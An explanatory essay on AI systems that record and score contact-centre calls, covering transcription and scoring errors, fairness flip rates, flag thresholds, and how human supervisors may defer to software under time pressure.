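# AI monitoring and human decisions in contact centres and similar workplaces

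## What the AI watches and what people decide

A contact centre is the part of an organisation, or a company it hires, that deals with customers by phone, email and chat. Many contact centres now use AI to record, transcribe and score every call, and many of their managers say that people still make the decisions. One public example is Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills, probate and estates, whose use of an OpenAI model the Guardian reported in October 2026. According to N1's *Promatraju vas. Bilježe apsolutno svaku riječ*, a Croatian account of the Guardian's story, the model assesses more than 50 elements of each call. Managers receive a percentage score for the call and a pass or fail on individual criteria, which they use to assess their staff. The system covers a few dozen employees so far and is partly intended to find ways for them to sell more.

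The firm describes itself as the UK's largest regulated provider of wills (Legal Futures, *Huge growth in income and profit at Co-op Legal Services*). Co-op (2025) had already credited AI with resolving clients' probate cases more quickly, and the new system applies AI to the staff as well.

Co-op's reply to its critics is that the AI is a supporting tool and makes no decisions. The employee who spoke anonymously to the Guardian objected to how much the system monitors. The employee found it acceptable for someone to listen in occasionally to check compliance, but said the system now monitors every word, for hours a day, on calls with people who have often just lost a relative. Co-op and the employee could both be right, because a system can monitor every word and still leave the decisions to people.

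### Who does what in a contact centre

Call handlers are the employees who talk to customers. (The industry calls them "agents", a word that now also means a kind of AI software.) They work in teams, each under a supervisor who manages, coaches and assesses them. Larger centres also employ quality assurance (QA) analysts, who check calls or messages against a list of criteria to judge how well the call handler dealt with them. ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), based on a survey of 215 UK contact-centre managers and directors, found that team leaders and managers evaluate calls in the large majority of centres. Among large operations, 78 per cent also have a dedicated quality team and 64 per cent have a compliance team that evaluates calls.

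The list of criteria is called a scorecard. Some items are simple, such as whether the call handler greeted the customer or acknowledged the customer's concern. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work at Observe.AI, a company in the field, give these examples in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. Other items are much harder to apply. For *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and colleagues (2025) worked with the emergency call centre in Nashville, Tennessee, and wrote out 2,215 separate requirements for 57 general types of call. The single item "address check" contains four of them: the call handler asks for the address early on, the caller gives a valid one, the call handler verifies it against nearby places, and the call handler verifies it again before the call ends. Other requirements depend on the facts. The call handler should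 advise raising the limb after an animal bite, but should warn against it if the animal was a snake. The possible answers on the Nashville form are yes, no, caller refused and not applicable. The last two protect call handlers from failing an item they could not control.

Scores lead to coaching, which is feedback and practice meant to improve a call handler's work. In a typical session, the supervisor plays part of a call and discusses with the handler what to do differently. Coaching is separate from discipline, though a bad score can lead to either. Some calls end in a referral, which passes the customer or the case to another team or service, such as a specialist unit, investigators or an ambulance. Call handlers usually make referrals during the call, but a reviewer (anyone who checks an AI output before or after someone acts on it) may make one later.

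### From a few calls to all of them

Contact centres recorded calls long before they had AI to score them. In ContactBabel's survey, 96 per cent of centres record calls, and two thirds of those record every call in full. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in UK telecoms and finance call centres. Of those workers, 81.3 per cent were under constant voice recording, typically combined with sentiment analysis, software that estimates a speaker's mood.

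Centres lacked the time to listen to every call. Reviewers working by hand typically cover less than 5 per cent of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan and colleagues. In Nashville the figure was 3.32 per cent, or 2,000 to 2,300 calls a month, at an average of 11.5 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing every call would take between 11,500 and 13,300 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 70 people.

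Small random samples often miss bad calls. If a centre reviews 3.32 per cent of calls at random and a call handler deals badly with ten calls in a month, the chance that nobody reviews any of the ten is about 71 per cent (0.9668 to the tenth power). ContactBabel says that most of the benefit of QA comes from studying the best and worst calls, and that a small random sample is unlikely to contain either. Sampling can also be hard on the call handler, because if a supervisor reviews five calls a month, one call from a bad afternoon can make up a fifth of the evidence.

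Automated QA, in which software scores the calls, removes this sampling error, but it introduces scoring errors of its own and can misapply the same criterion on every call. It also changes how human reviewers spend their time. Chen and colleagues report that their system, which combines a language model with formal logic, had helped review 1,701 real calls in Nashville and saved an estimated 311.85 working hours, or 11 minutes per call. If those calls would otherwise have taken the usual 11.5 minutes each to review, the estimate leaves about half a minute per call for a person to check the result.

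In ContactBabel's survey, 80 per cent of respondents who combine call recording with analytics said that recording was very useful for speeding up QA, against 28 per cent of those without analytics. A supplier of such software sponsored the chapter, so the figures call for some caution, but the gap is large. Nine in ten respondents also said that they were short of time or resources to coach and train. Software can multiply the number of calls that seem to need attention without giving staff more time to deal with them.

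Researchers were debating total surveillance in call centres well before AI monitoring. In 1998 Fernie and Metcalf described call handlers as "constantly visible" and compared the call centre to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking. In *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'*, Bain and Taylor (2000) rejected the idea that supervisors' power had become perfect and described how workers at a telecommunications call centre resisted it. The practice of sampling calls gave some support to both sides, because a supervisor could listen to any call but did not listen to most. Scoring every call removes workers' uncertainty about whether a call is being monitored, which is close to what the Co-op employee complained of. Whether Fernie and Metcalf were right about power still depends on what managers do with the results. *Surveillance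 and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes employers using the recorded data to rate, rank and discipline workers, though an employer could collect the same data without doing any of these things.

### Monitoring scope and decision authority

*Monitoring scope* covers what an AI system may observe and analyse, for what purpose, and who sees the result. It is separate from *decision authority*, which is the right to decide what happens to a worker, customer or case.

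*Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers any form of monitoring of people who work on an organisation's behalf, on or off the premises and in or out of working hours. The ICO adds that employers increasingly use data analytics to infer workers' performance and wellbeing. An employer can therefore widen the scope of monitoring without recording anything more, by running sentiment analysis on calls it used to keep only in case of disputes, or by showing compliance scores to a sales manager. Co-op uses the same scores for both quality and sales.

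Scope and authority vary independently. The Nashville system has a very wide scope, since its designers mean it to check every call against every applicable requirement, yet its output is a form for trainers and call handlers to use. In some centres that record only part of their calls, software uses only the caller's phone number to determine whether to record, and no person reviews the choice. This simple rule hardly counts as AI, but it gives the software authority that the Nashville system lacks, though only over a small matter. An employer could also combine wide scope with full authority, for instance by letting software score every call and adjust bonuses without review.

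A promise about what the AI monitors is therefore separate from a promise about who makes decisions. Assuring workers that people decide doesn't address an objection to constant analysis. Reducing monitoring to one call in twenty wouldn't help a worker whose bonus depends on an automatic score for that one call.

### One missed disclosure, step by step

A decision has several parts, so saying that "the AI" or "a person" makes it is still too coarse. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the selection stage, for example, software might list several options, recommend one, or choose one unless a person vetoes it.

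A call handler might sell a service by phone without telling the customer about a right to cancel, even though the law requires the firm to do so.

1. **Acquiring information.** The software records the call and turns it into text. A person can take over by choosing which calls to record, or by listening to the audio instead of relying on the transcript. This matters more than it may seem. If a colleague gave the disclosure before transferring the customer, the proof sits in a different recording, and someone has to think of looking for it.

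2. **Analysing it.** The model compares the transcript with the scorecard, marks the item as failed and raises a flag, an output that marks the call for someone's attention. A QA analyst can check the call and confirm or overturn the result. Vendors try to make this quick: Digisensus' *AI Call & Chat QA Scoring Software* advertises that it pins a missed mandatory disclosure to the exact second in the recording. A pointer of that kind helps less with an omission than with a false statement, since a reviewer has to go through the rest of the call to be sure that the words never came.

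3. **Selecting a decision.** The firm could record a fail against the call handler, arrange coaching, ask the compliance team to contact the customer, or do nothing because the customer already had the terms by email. Software can rank these options or pick one. A supervisor takes over by choosing, and needs to know about the email to choose well.

4. **Carrying it out.** The fail goes into the call handler's file, the session into the calendar and the letter to the customer. A person can do these things by hand, or hold them back until someone has approved them. In the Digisensus product a critical violation blocks sign-off until a manager has reviewed it, so the software does act alone here, but only to bring a person in.

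Co-op says its software does the first two stages and managers do the other two. Any such account is weakest at the border between analysis and decision. "The call handler did not mention the right to cancel" is a finding. If that finding lowers the call handler's monthly figure without anyone confirming it, the worker is affected by an outcome that no person chose. The same scoring software can therefore produce either information or a decision, depending on what consequences the employer attaches to a pass or fail.

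The four stages are more useful for locating a handover than for predicting how people will behave at it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators do in complex workplaces and that the models' predictions can fail to match real-life observations. A diagram that places a supervisor at stage three is therefore not evidence that the supervisor does much there.

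### A score, a coaching session and a referral

The missed disclosure could lead to three different decisions, and a mistake in each would land on different people.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that QA scores directly influence call handlers' pay, promotion and careers. A wrong score is easy to reverse in principle, because somebody can listen to the recording and change the number. It gets harder once the score has gone into an average, a ranking or a bonus. Workers also need a way to complain. The researchers writing in Social Europe found that employees in some call centres can ask a manager to review a negatively scored call, while in others such a review is hard to get. Workers who cannot see the scoring criteria may not know that they have anything to contest.

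Coaching also affects the call handler, but less severely. An unnecessary session wastes perhaps an hour, and a supervisor who has misread the problem can realise this during the conversation and drop the subject. Bad advice does more damage, because the call handler may repeat it to customers for weeks before anyone corrects it.

A referral mainly affects the customer, or someone the customer is calling about. In the disclosure case, the compliance team can usually repair the harm by writing to the customer. In other cases the harm may be permanent. The time lost when an ambulance is sent an hour late cannot be recovered, and a customer wrongly referred to fraud investigators may struggle to clear their name. Timing therefore matters more for referrals than for scores or coaching, because software that checks calls after they end can improve later calls but often can't help the person who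 has already called.

The main argument for having AI monitor calls and people make the decisions is that software can check every call against the same criteria, which no affordable number of reviewers could do. People can then consider what the recording leaves out, answer to the worker or customer concerned, and stop a mistake before it does harm.

The main concern is that a supervisor with hundreds of results and little time may simply approve them. The supervisor would then keep formal authority (the recognised right to decide), while the software would have real authority (effective control over what is decided). The software also determines which calls reach the supervisor, so the supervisor may never see a problem that the software misses.

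## How a call becomes a score or flag, and how often it is wrong

Before software can flag a call, it has to record the call, turn the speech into text, work out who said what, answer every question on the scorecard and combine the answers. An error at an early step carries into later ones. A supervisor who sees only a percentage score can't tell whether it is low because the call went badly or because the software transcribed it incorrectly.

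### Turning speech into text

A score or flag can be wrong because part of the call was never recorded. Some centres pause the recording while a customer reads out card details, and if the call handler forgets to restart it, the rest of the call is missing. The software cannot distinguish a disclosure made during the missing part from one that was never made.

Speech recognition software then transcribes the call. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues worked with transcripts that had a word error rate of 11.2 per cent. At that rate, a 20-word statement of the right to cancel would contain about two errors. Most such errors are harmless, because a language model can often infer a garbled word from the words around it. But it can also wrongly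 credit the call handler with saying a required sentence correctly.

Some of the errors fall on the names and numbers that make up most of an identity or address check. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) examined conversations with AI voice agents, which are programs that talk to customers in place of a call handler. Speech recognition had significant trouble with names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, in some cases even after the user had spelled out a name. In Nashville's address check, one wrong digit in the transcript could make a correct verification look like a failed one.

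Speech recognition tends to make more errors with accents that are rare in its training recordings. A call handler with such an accent could therefore lose marks for sentences the software failed to recognise. A handler who serves many customers with such accents could also lose marks, because some scorecard items depend on the customer's reply.

The software also has to assign each line to a speaker. This is easy if the phone system records the two parties on separate channels. If both voices share one channel, the software must tell them apart by sound, which is hardest when people speak at the same time. A mix-up can reverse the result. One healthcare item in the study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues forbids the call handler to state a customer's date of birth before the customer has given it, but allows the handler to confirm it afterwards. If the software swaps the speakers, a correct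 identity check looks like a privacy violation.

### Answering the scorecard

For each item on the scorecard, the language model receives the transcript, the question and usually some sub-criteria. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues prompted the model to list evidence from the conversation for each sub-criterion, combine it into a rationale, give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then answer the question. A reviewer can then check the evidence against the recording. This check is necessary because the model generates the evidence and rationale in the same way as the answer, and a fluent rationale can accompany a wrong answer.

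Some errors come from the scorecard rather than the model. The study used 30 questions from real scorecards, and the researchers classed 20 as subjective. One asks whether the customer had a positive experience. Its sub-criteria call for a yes if the experience was positive or neutral, with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end, so a customer who politely gives up would count as having had a positive experience. Even if a model applied this rule perfectly, the centre would learn little about how customers felt.

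Other questions have clear answers that are not in the transcript. If a call handler tells a customer that a refund went out on Tuesday, only the payment system can show whether that is true. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* lists this among the risks of automated QA and advises firms to separate the questions they can answer using the conversation from those that need other data.

Ideally, a model would decline to answer a question it cannot settle, but *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) found that many rarely do. The researchers, who work at the contact-centre software company Dialpad, tested 22 models. Nine were "decision models", which pick one answer from a fixed list and attach a probability to it instead of generating text. In one task, the models had to match a customer's request to a list of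 possible intents, and some requests matched none of them. Eight of the nine decision models correctly identified only 6 to 27 per cent of the requests that had no match. Google's identified 87 per cent, so the weakness is not inherent in the method. The QA questions allowed only yes or no, so they did not test this, but a firm whose scorecard includes "not applicable" would do well to check how often its software uses that answer.

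Laskar and colleagues compared the models' answers to those yes-or-no questions with labels that Dialpad had stored for real calls. Accuracy ranged from 73 to 88 per cent on 1,036 questions about service quality, and from 75 to 87.5 per cent on 2,938 questions about whether the call handler had carried out a specific step, such as verifying the caller's identity. The best results were almost the same for both types of question, although one might expect procedural steps to be much easier to score.

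Nobody documented how the stored labels were produced, so some of the models' "errors" may be correct answers to calls that a person had labelled wrongly. These figures also don't show the best that AI can do, because the researchers chose small or cheap models for the test and kept stronger ones as a reference for other tasks. That choice is realistic for a centre that asks dozens of questions about every call. In the study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, which used different questions and took the majority vote of three trained annotators as the correct answer, 18 models scored from 66 to 94 per cent.

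Even with an accuracy of 88 per cent, software would get about six elements wrong on an average call if it applied a scorecard as long as Co-op's.

Confidence scores can help to find wrong answers. Laskar and colleagues found that three of the decision models were right on 91 to 96 per cent of the QA and procedural questions they answered with a probability of at least 0.9. A centre could accept those answers and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model, but a reviewer who checked only the less confident answers would miss the 4 to 9 per cent of confident ones that were wrong.

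### The same call with a different name

Overall accuracy also hides a question that matters a great deal to a call handler, which is whether the verdict depends on anything besides the call. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues set out to measure this. They took 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries, made altered versions of them and had 18 language models score the versions. The alterations covered 13 dimensions in three groups:

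- **Identity:** the call handler's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability.
- **Context:** past QA scores, notes from earlier coaching, the call handler's role, the type of customer, and irrelevant details such as the weather.
- **Style:** how direct, polite, formal or emotional the call handler's wording was.

The researchers had a language model change or insert names, pronouns or phrases in the transcript to vary identity and style. To vary most kinds of context, they put a short header above the unchanged conversation. Another model checked that each rewritten transcript kept its meaning, and human checkers confirmed this for about 98 per cent of those they audited.

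The main measure is the counterfactual flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the yes-or-no verdict changed:

*Flip rate = number of pairs with different verdicts ÷ (number of calls × number of pairs per call)*

A pair is two versions of the same call. The study used six ethnic groups, for example, so each call has 15 possible pairs. If the verdict differed between the two versions in one of those pairs, the call's flip rate would be about 7 per cent.

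The average flip rate across all dimensions ranged from 5.4 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0 per cent for the small Llama 3.2 3B. The rates differed widely between dimensions.

| What the researchers varied | Average flip rate across 18 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same transcript, scored again) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting religion | 6.3% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
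| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Past QA scores | 9.0% |
| Name and phrases suggesting religion | 9.2% |
| Type of customer | 9.6% |
| Name and phrases suggesting ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Notes from earlier coaching had by far the largest effect. The models also wrote coaching feedback, which included a score out of 100 for how much the call handler needed to improve. For the same call, that score changed by almost 26 points on average when the notes changed. A centre might well give its software such notes to personalise coaching. If it uses the same software to score calls, a call handler's past reputation could affect the score for a new call.

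The researchers then told eight of the models to rely only on the dialogue and disregard identity and outside context. The flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points for seven models and rose by 0.3 points for the other. They reasonably call the improvement modest, although four points is a considerable share of a rate of around ten percent. A centre can address some of the problem more simply by removing names, past scores and coaching notes before giving the model the call.

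A flip shows that a model is inconsistent, but not which verdict is wrong. If a model passes a call when the handler is "John" and fails the same call when he is "Sathya", and the name doesn't change the correct answer, the error could be either John's pass or Sathya's fail. The flip rate does set a minimum for errors. Each flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, so a flip rate of 13 per cent means that at least 6.5 per cent of the verdicts across all the pairs tested were wrong. It sets no maximum, because a model that failed every call would have a flip rate of zero, even if many of those calls should have passed.

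The flip rate also doesn't show which group a model favours. A model that favoured John as often as Sathya could have the same flip rate as one that always favoured John, though only the second would disadvantage a group. The researchers argue that the flips are systematic because there were more of them than when a model scored an unchanged transcript twice. That comparison rules out pure randomness in the model's output, but not a general sensitivity to small changes in the text. Such sensitivity could account for some of the flips, since changing the politeness of a few phrases produced about as many as changing the gender.

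Some of the edits were also clumsier than the checks suggest. To mark one call handler as white, the software replaced the word "how" near the start of a call with "howdy folks, how's it going?" A QA analyst might reasonably react to that line whatever the call handler's ethnicity. Because the researchers edited written transcripts, their figures leave out any unfairness that arises earlier, when the software mistranscribes accented speech.

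The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells automated QA, but the results are unfavourable to the technology, so the company's interests are less likely to have shaped them. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the real transcripts because they are proprietary. The test used the researchers' own prompts on general-purpose models, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so a buyer cannot use the results to determine the flip rate of any particular product.

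### Where models score as people do

Singh and colleagues, who work at the customer-service software firm Sprinklr, compared scoring by language models with scoring by people on a wider range of qualities. They studied AI voice agents, not human staff. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and three trained annotators scored the same 242 conversations about retail orders and telecoms faults, using the same definitions.

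The models' scores were close to the human annotators' scores on turn efficiency (how directly the voice agent finished the task) and on whether the agent asked for confirmation when it needed to. On user experience, the models' scores were about twice as high as the annotators'.

The largest gap was in the safe handling of irreversible actions in telecoms, where the main annotator's scores averaged 0.99 out of 1 and both models' scores averaged about 0.2. The gap was much smaller in retail. Singh and colleagues trace much of the telecoms gap to cases such as a locked SIM card, where the safe course is to transfer the customer to a person. The models sometimes credited the voice agent for the transfer and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. The same ambiguity could easily affect human call handlers, since a scorecard that rewards resolving an issue on the first call can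 give them a lower score for correctly passing it on.

The models were also poor at counting how many turns a voice agent needed to recover from a speech recognition error. They often gave values below one, although recovery takes at least one turn by definition. People found this hard too. For one set of telecoms conversations, the three annotators' averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns.

The comparison is rough because it sets the average human score for a group of conversations against the average model score. Two scorers can have the same average and disagree about every conversation. The good results on turn efficiency therefore show that the models were neither too strict nor too lenient overall, but they don't show how accurate the score for a single call is, which a call handler would want to know.

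### How far people agree with each other

Every accuracy figure so far depends on somebody's judgement of the correct answer, and trained people often judge differently, as the annotators did. The closest evidence on the size of this problem comes from other kinds of marking.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compares human and AI marks for graduate students' academic writing. Human assessors almost always agreed with each other more than with the models, and the models agreed with each other much more than with people. A centre that uses a second model to check the first should therefore be careful about treating their agreement as confirmation, because both may make the same mistake. In the study, agreement was closer for grammar, vocabulary and the use of source material than for the other criteria.

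However, agreement among people doesn't prove they are right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu (2026) had three trained people and five AI models label 2,560 messages from educators, using a list of 72 labels. Liu measured agreement as the number of labels two coders both applied to a message, divided by the number either applied. Pairs of people averaged 0.52, while pairs of a person and a model averaged only 0.30, so the models had done worse by the usual standard.

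Liu then showed pairs of labelled messages to an independent expert who didn't know which labels came from people. The expert preferred the human labels 51.5 per cent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. For several labels, the expert preferred the models' reading to one the people had agreed on. The expert can also be wrong, and labelling messages differs from scoring calls, but the result makes it hard to treat disagreement with a QA team as proof of a model's error.

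Many evaluations never measure how much people agree with each other. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores chatbot replies at the US retailer Lowe's. Four people labelled 12,980 records for it, an unusually large number, but each record received only one label, so the data can't be used to tell how often a second person would have chosen differently. The system automatically redoes results that are incomplete or in the wrong format, but this check does not catch a wrong verdict in the right format.

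The consultancy McKinsey estimates, from its early work in the area, that largely automated QA could be more than 90 per cent accurate, against 70 to 80 per cent for manual scoring. It does not explain how it decided which scores were correct. If the correct score is the one a panel of experienced assessors agrees on, 70 to 80 per cent is plausible for a single assessor, and so is a higher figure for a model with carefully tuned prompts. But if the panel is wrong about what makes a good call, the model will reproduce that error more closely than any assessor.

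A centre can cheaply measure how often its own assessors agree instead of relying on estimates. Several assessors score the same hundred calls without seeing each other's answers or the model's. If they agree on 95 per cent of identity checks but only 70 per cent of judgements about empathy, no model can match all of them on empathy, and the centre should give empathy scores less weight.

### A sentence and a feeling

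Call handlers express empathy in words, but some systems also infer how a person feels from pitch, loudness and pace. Inferring feelings this way is a much weaker measurement than checking whether someone said a required sentence.

Software that checks whether a sentence was spoken may miss it because of a transcription error or unusual phrasing, but anyone can replay the call and settle the matter. A speaker's feelings can't be checked this way because they are not in the recording. The software has to classify how the voice sounds and then infer the feeling from that, and both steps can fail. A loud speaker may be angry, but may also have poor hearing or a bad line, and people differ in how they normally speak. The second step is especially doubtful for call handlers, because sounding warm and calm is part of their job whatever they feel.

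Testing such a system is difficult for the same reason. Developers usually need recordings that listeners have labelled as angry, sad or neutral, but those labels are guesses too, so matching them perfectly would not show that the system had identified the speakers' feelings correctly. Asking the speakers would be better, but people don't always report their feelings accurately, and few customers would answer after every call.

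Even a correct inference may reveal nothing about the quality of the service. On Co-op's probate calls, a system could detect customers' grief without error, and a call handler whose customers were the most recently bereaved would then have the worst emotional scores. The cause of a feeling is a further inference, which a measurement of tone cannot supply. (The EU largely bans employers from inferring workers' emotions in this way.)

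A centre that wants to assess empathy could instead ask whether the call handler acknowledged the bereavement and avoided making the customer repeat painful details. Both questions still require judgement, but a reviewer can point to the words in the call that support each answer.

### From many verdicts to one flag

Once the model has answered the questions, the software combines the answers, commonly by giving each item a weight and calculating a percentage. Averaging over many calls removes much of the random error but not all of the distortion. Suppose one call handler verifies the caller's identity on 95 per cent of calls and another on 85 per cent, and that the model judges any call correctly 88 per cent of the time. Over thousands of calls, the first will score about 84 per cent and the second about 77. Both scores are too low, and the real difference of ten points has shrunk to less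 than eight.

Serious items usually need a different rule, because a high average could hide a privacy breach. The centre may flag any call that fails even one critical item, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of items. If there are 20 critical items and the model wrongly fails each of them on 1 per cent of calls that have no critical failures, about 18 per cent of those calls will be flagged, assuming the errors are independent.

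The centre also has to choose a threshold, such as the level of confidence at which a suspected breach becomes a flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls contain a serious breach, and a system catches 90 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound calls. It correctly flags 90 calls and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only about 15 per cent (90 of 585), and it misses ten breaches.

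Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed breaches. The table adds two invented but plausible settings for the same system. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends 11.5 minutes on each flag, as in Nashville.

| Threshold | Breaches caught | Sound calls flagged | Total flags | Precision | Breaches missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 | 169 | 41% | 30 | 32 |
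| Middle | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% | 10 | 112 |
| Low | 97 | 1,188 | 1,285 | 8% | 3 | 246 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more breaches but raises 416 more flags, or about 21 for each extra breach. Lowering it from middle to low finds only seven more breaches, with 100 more flags for each. The extra flags might be worth reviewing for calls in which someone's life was in danger, but almost certainly not for a missing greeting. Reviewers who have to dismiss five or six wrong flags for every right one may also start to dismiss the right ones.

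Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the centre needs a better system, clearer criteria or cleaner recordings. If the middle setting wrongly flagged 1 per cent of sound calls rather than 5 per cent and still caught 90 breaches, its precision would rise from 15 to 48 per cent.

Precision is so low in the example mainly because breaches are rare. If half of the 10,000 calls contained a breach, the same system would raise 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, a precision of 95 per cent. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues balanced their test data so that yes and no were equally common. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it makes the accuracy figures a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in a centre where breaches are rare. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the system in the example is right on 95 per cent of calls,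 while one that never flagged anything would be right on 99 per cent and miss every breach.

A centre can measure precision by recording which flags its reviewers confirm. Missed breaches are much harder to count. At the middle threshold, the ten missed breaches are among 9,415 unflagged calls. If reviewers checked 200 of those calls at random, they would most likely find no breaches, even if the system had missed twice as many.

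## When the person with the last word follows the machine

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a superior can keep the formal right to make a decision while a subordinate gains real authority over it. One of its examples is a company's top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose. The explanation depends on who has the information, so much of it also applies to a supervisor who relies on scoring software.

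### A supervisor who sees only a score

In the model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, or none. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, and at first they can't tell the projects apart. Both can investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and a higher probability costs more effort. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who proposes his favourite if he has found one. His proposal is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. She is free to refuse, but if she picked another project blindly she might get a very bad one, so she does best to approve his. Her expected payoff is:

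*EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort*

The superior has formal authority in every case, but she has real authority only when she is informed.

Suppose a supervisor listens to one call in ten, the software gives a verdict on every call (*e* = 1), and accepting a verdict is on average 90 per cent as good as knowing what happened (*α* = 0.9). The software in effect decides nine calls out of ten. Leaving out the effort of listening, the supervisor's payoff is 0.91*B*, against 0.90*B* for a supervisor who never listens. With so little to gain, a busy person has good reason to approve scores without listening. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and a supervisor with hundreds of flags and a monthly deadline faces both.

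Unlike a subordinate, software has no interests of its own. If a supervisor approves every score, real authority passes to the people who chose the scorecard, the weights and the threshold, and they may work at head office or for the vendor. In the model, a superior benefits from interfering less because the subordinate then has more reason to look for good projects. A supervisor who stops checking scores gets no such benefit, because software doesn't respond to trust.

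Approving the machine's proposals only makes sense if they are, on average, better than doing nothing. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, 100 of which contained a serious breach, only 15 per cent of the flags at the middle threshold were correct. A supervisor who knew this and had no time to listen shouldn't record a fail for any of the flagged calls, but one who didn't know it might record a fail for all of them without listening.

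The form of the information matters too. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and at no cost, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A score of 62 per cent is soft, while a link to the sentence that caused a fail is closer to hard because the supervisor can listen to that sentence.

### When better software makes people less careful

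Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted this model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether an employer should give the final decision to a worker or to an AI. The AI finds the right answer with probability *E* at no extra cost, and the worker decides how hard to investigate. If the AI has the last word, the worker's findings matter only when the AI hasn't found the answer, so the worker is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Having the last word gives the worker more reason to investigate, because their findings then always count. But the worker's effort still falls as the AI improves, especially if they would be nearly as happy with the AI's recommendation as with their own choice.

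This loss of effort can cancel out everything the AI contributes. Suppose the worker and the employer want exactly the same thing, in which case it makes no difference who has the last word, and suppose a worker without AI finds the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the model gives these results:

| AI finds the answer | Worker finds the answer | At least one of them finds it |
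|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% |

An AI that finds the answer half the time leaves the employer worse off than having no AI, and one that finds it three-quarters of the time adds nothing. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best it could get, or even with one whose recommendations workers dislike, because both keep people investigating. Few contact centres would deliberately buy a less reliable AI, so Athey's more practical lesson is the one she gave Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

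These results come from a theoretical model, not from observing workers. The model assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is, but a real supervisor may overestimate it and relax too early. In the basic version of the model, the AI gives either the right answer or no answer. Real scoring software also gives wrong answers, so a contact centre could lose more from inattentive reviewers than the table suggests.

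### Three routes from software to decision

Monitoring software can shape a supervisor's decision even when the supervisor keeps the right to make it. The software can determine which calls anyone looks at. It can also anchor the supervisor's judgement by showing a score before the supervisor assesses the call. Finally, it can discourage disagreement if overturning a score takes more time or justification than accepting it.

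The choice of calls matters most when reviewers are short of time. At the middle threshold, the software in the 10,000-call example raised 585 flags, 90 of them correct. Checking them all would take 97.5 hours at ten minutes each. A team with 40 hours can check 240. If it takes them in no particular order and recognises every breach it hears, it will find about 37 (240 × 90 ÷ 585). The team would find two or three by listening to 240 random calls. The software lets reviewers find about 15 times as many breaches per hour, which is a strong argument for using it.

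The team still misses most of the breaches. About 53 are among the 345 flags that nobody opened, and ten are in calls that the software never flagged. The team could open every flag if it spent only four minutes on each, but it would then hear less than half of an average call. Otherwise, the centre needs a default rule for the unopened flags, and that rule will decide more cases than the team does. If unopened flags count as fails, about 292 compliant calls will be recorded as breaches, and if they lapse, nobody will deal with the 53 or so real ones.

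The order of the queue also makes a large difference. If the team starts with the flags above the high threshold, it gets through all 169 of them, which contain 70 breaches, and finds about three more in the next 71 flags. With the same software and the same 40 hours, the team then finds 73 breaches instead of 37. The order therefore determines which customers get help, though the person who configures the queue may think of it as a technical matter.

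The ten unflagged breaches are the hardest failures to notice. They are a product of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a flag, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, as in these ten cases, when they miss problems that the software did not flag. Unlike a wrong flag, a missed breach leaves no record that the call handler has a reason to dispute, and a customer who never heard about the right to cancel may not know there is anything to complain about.

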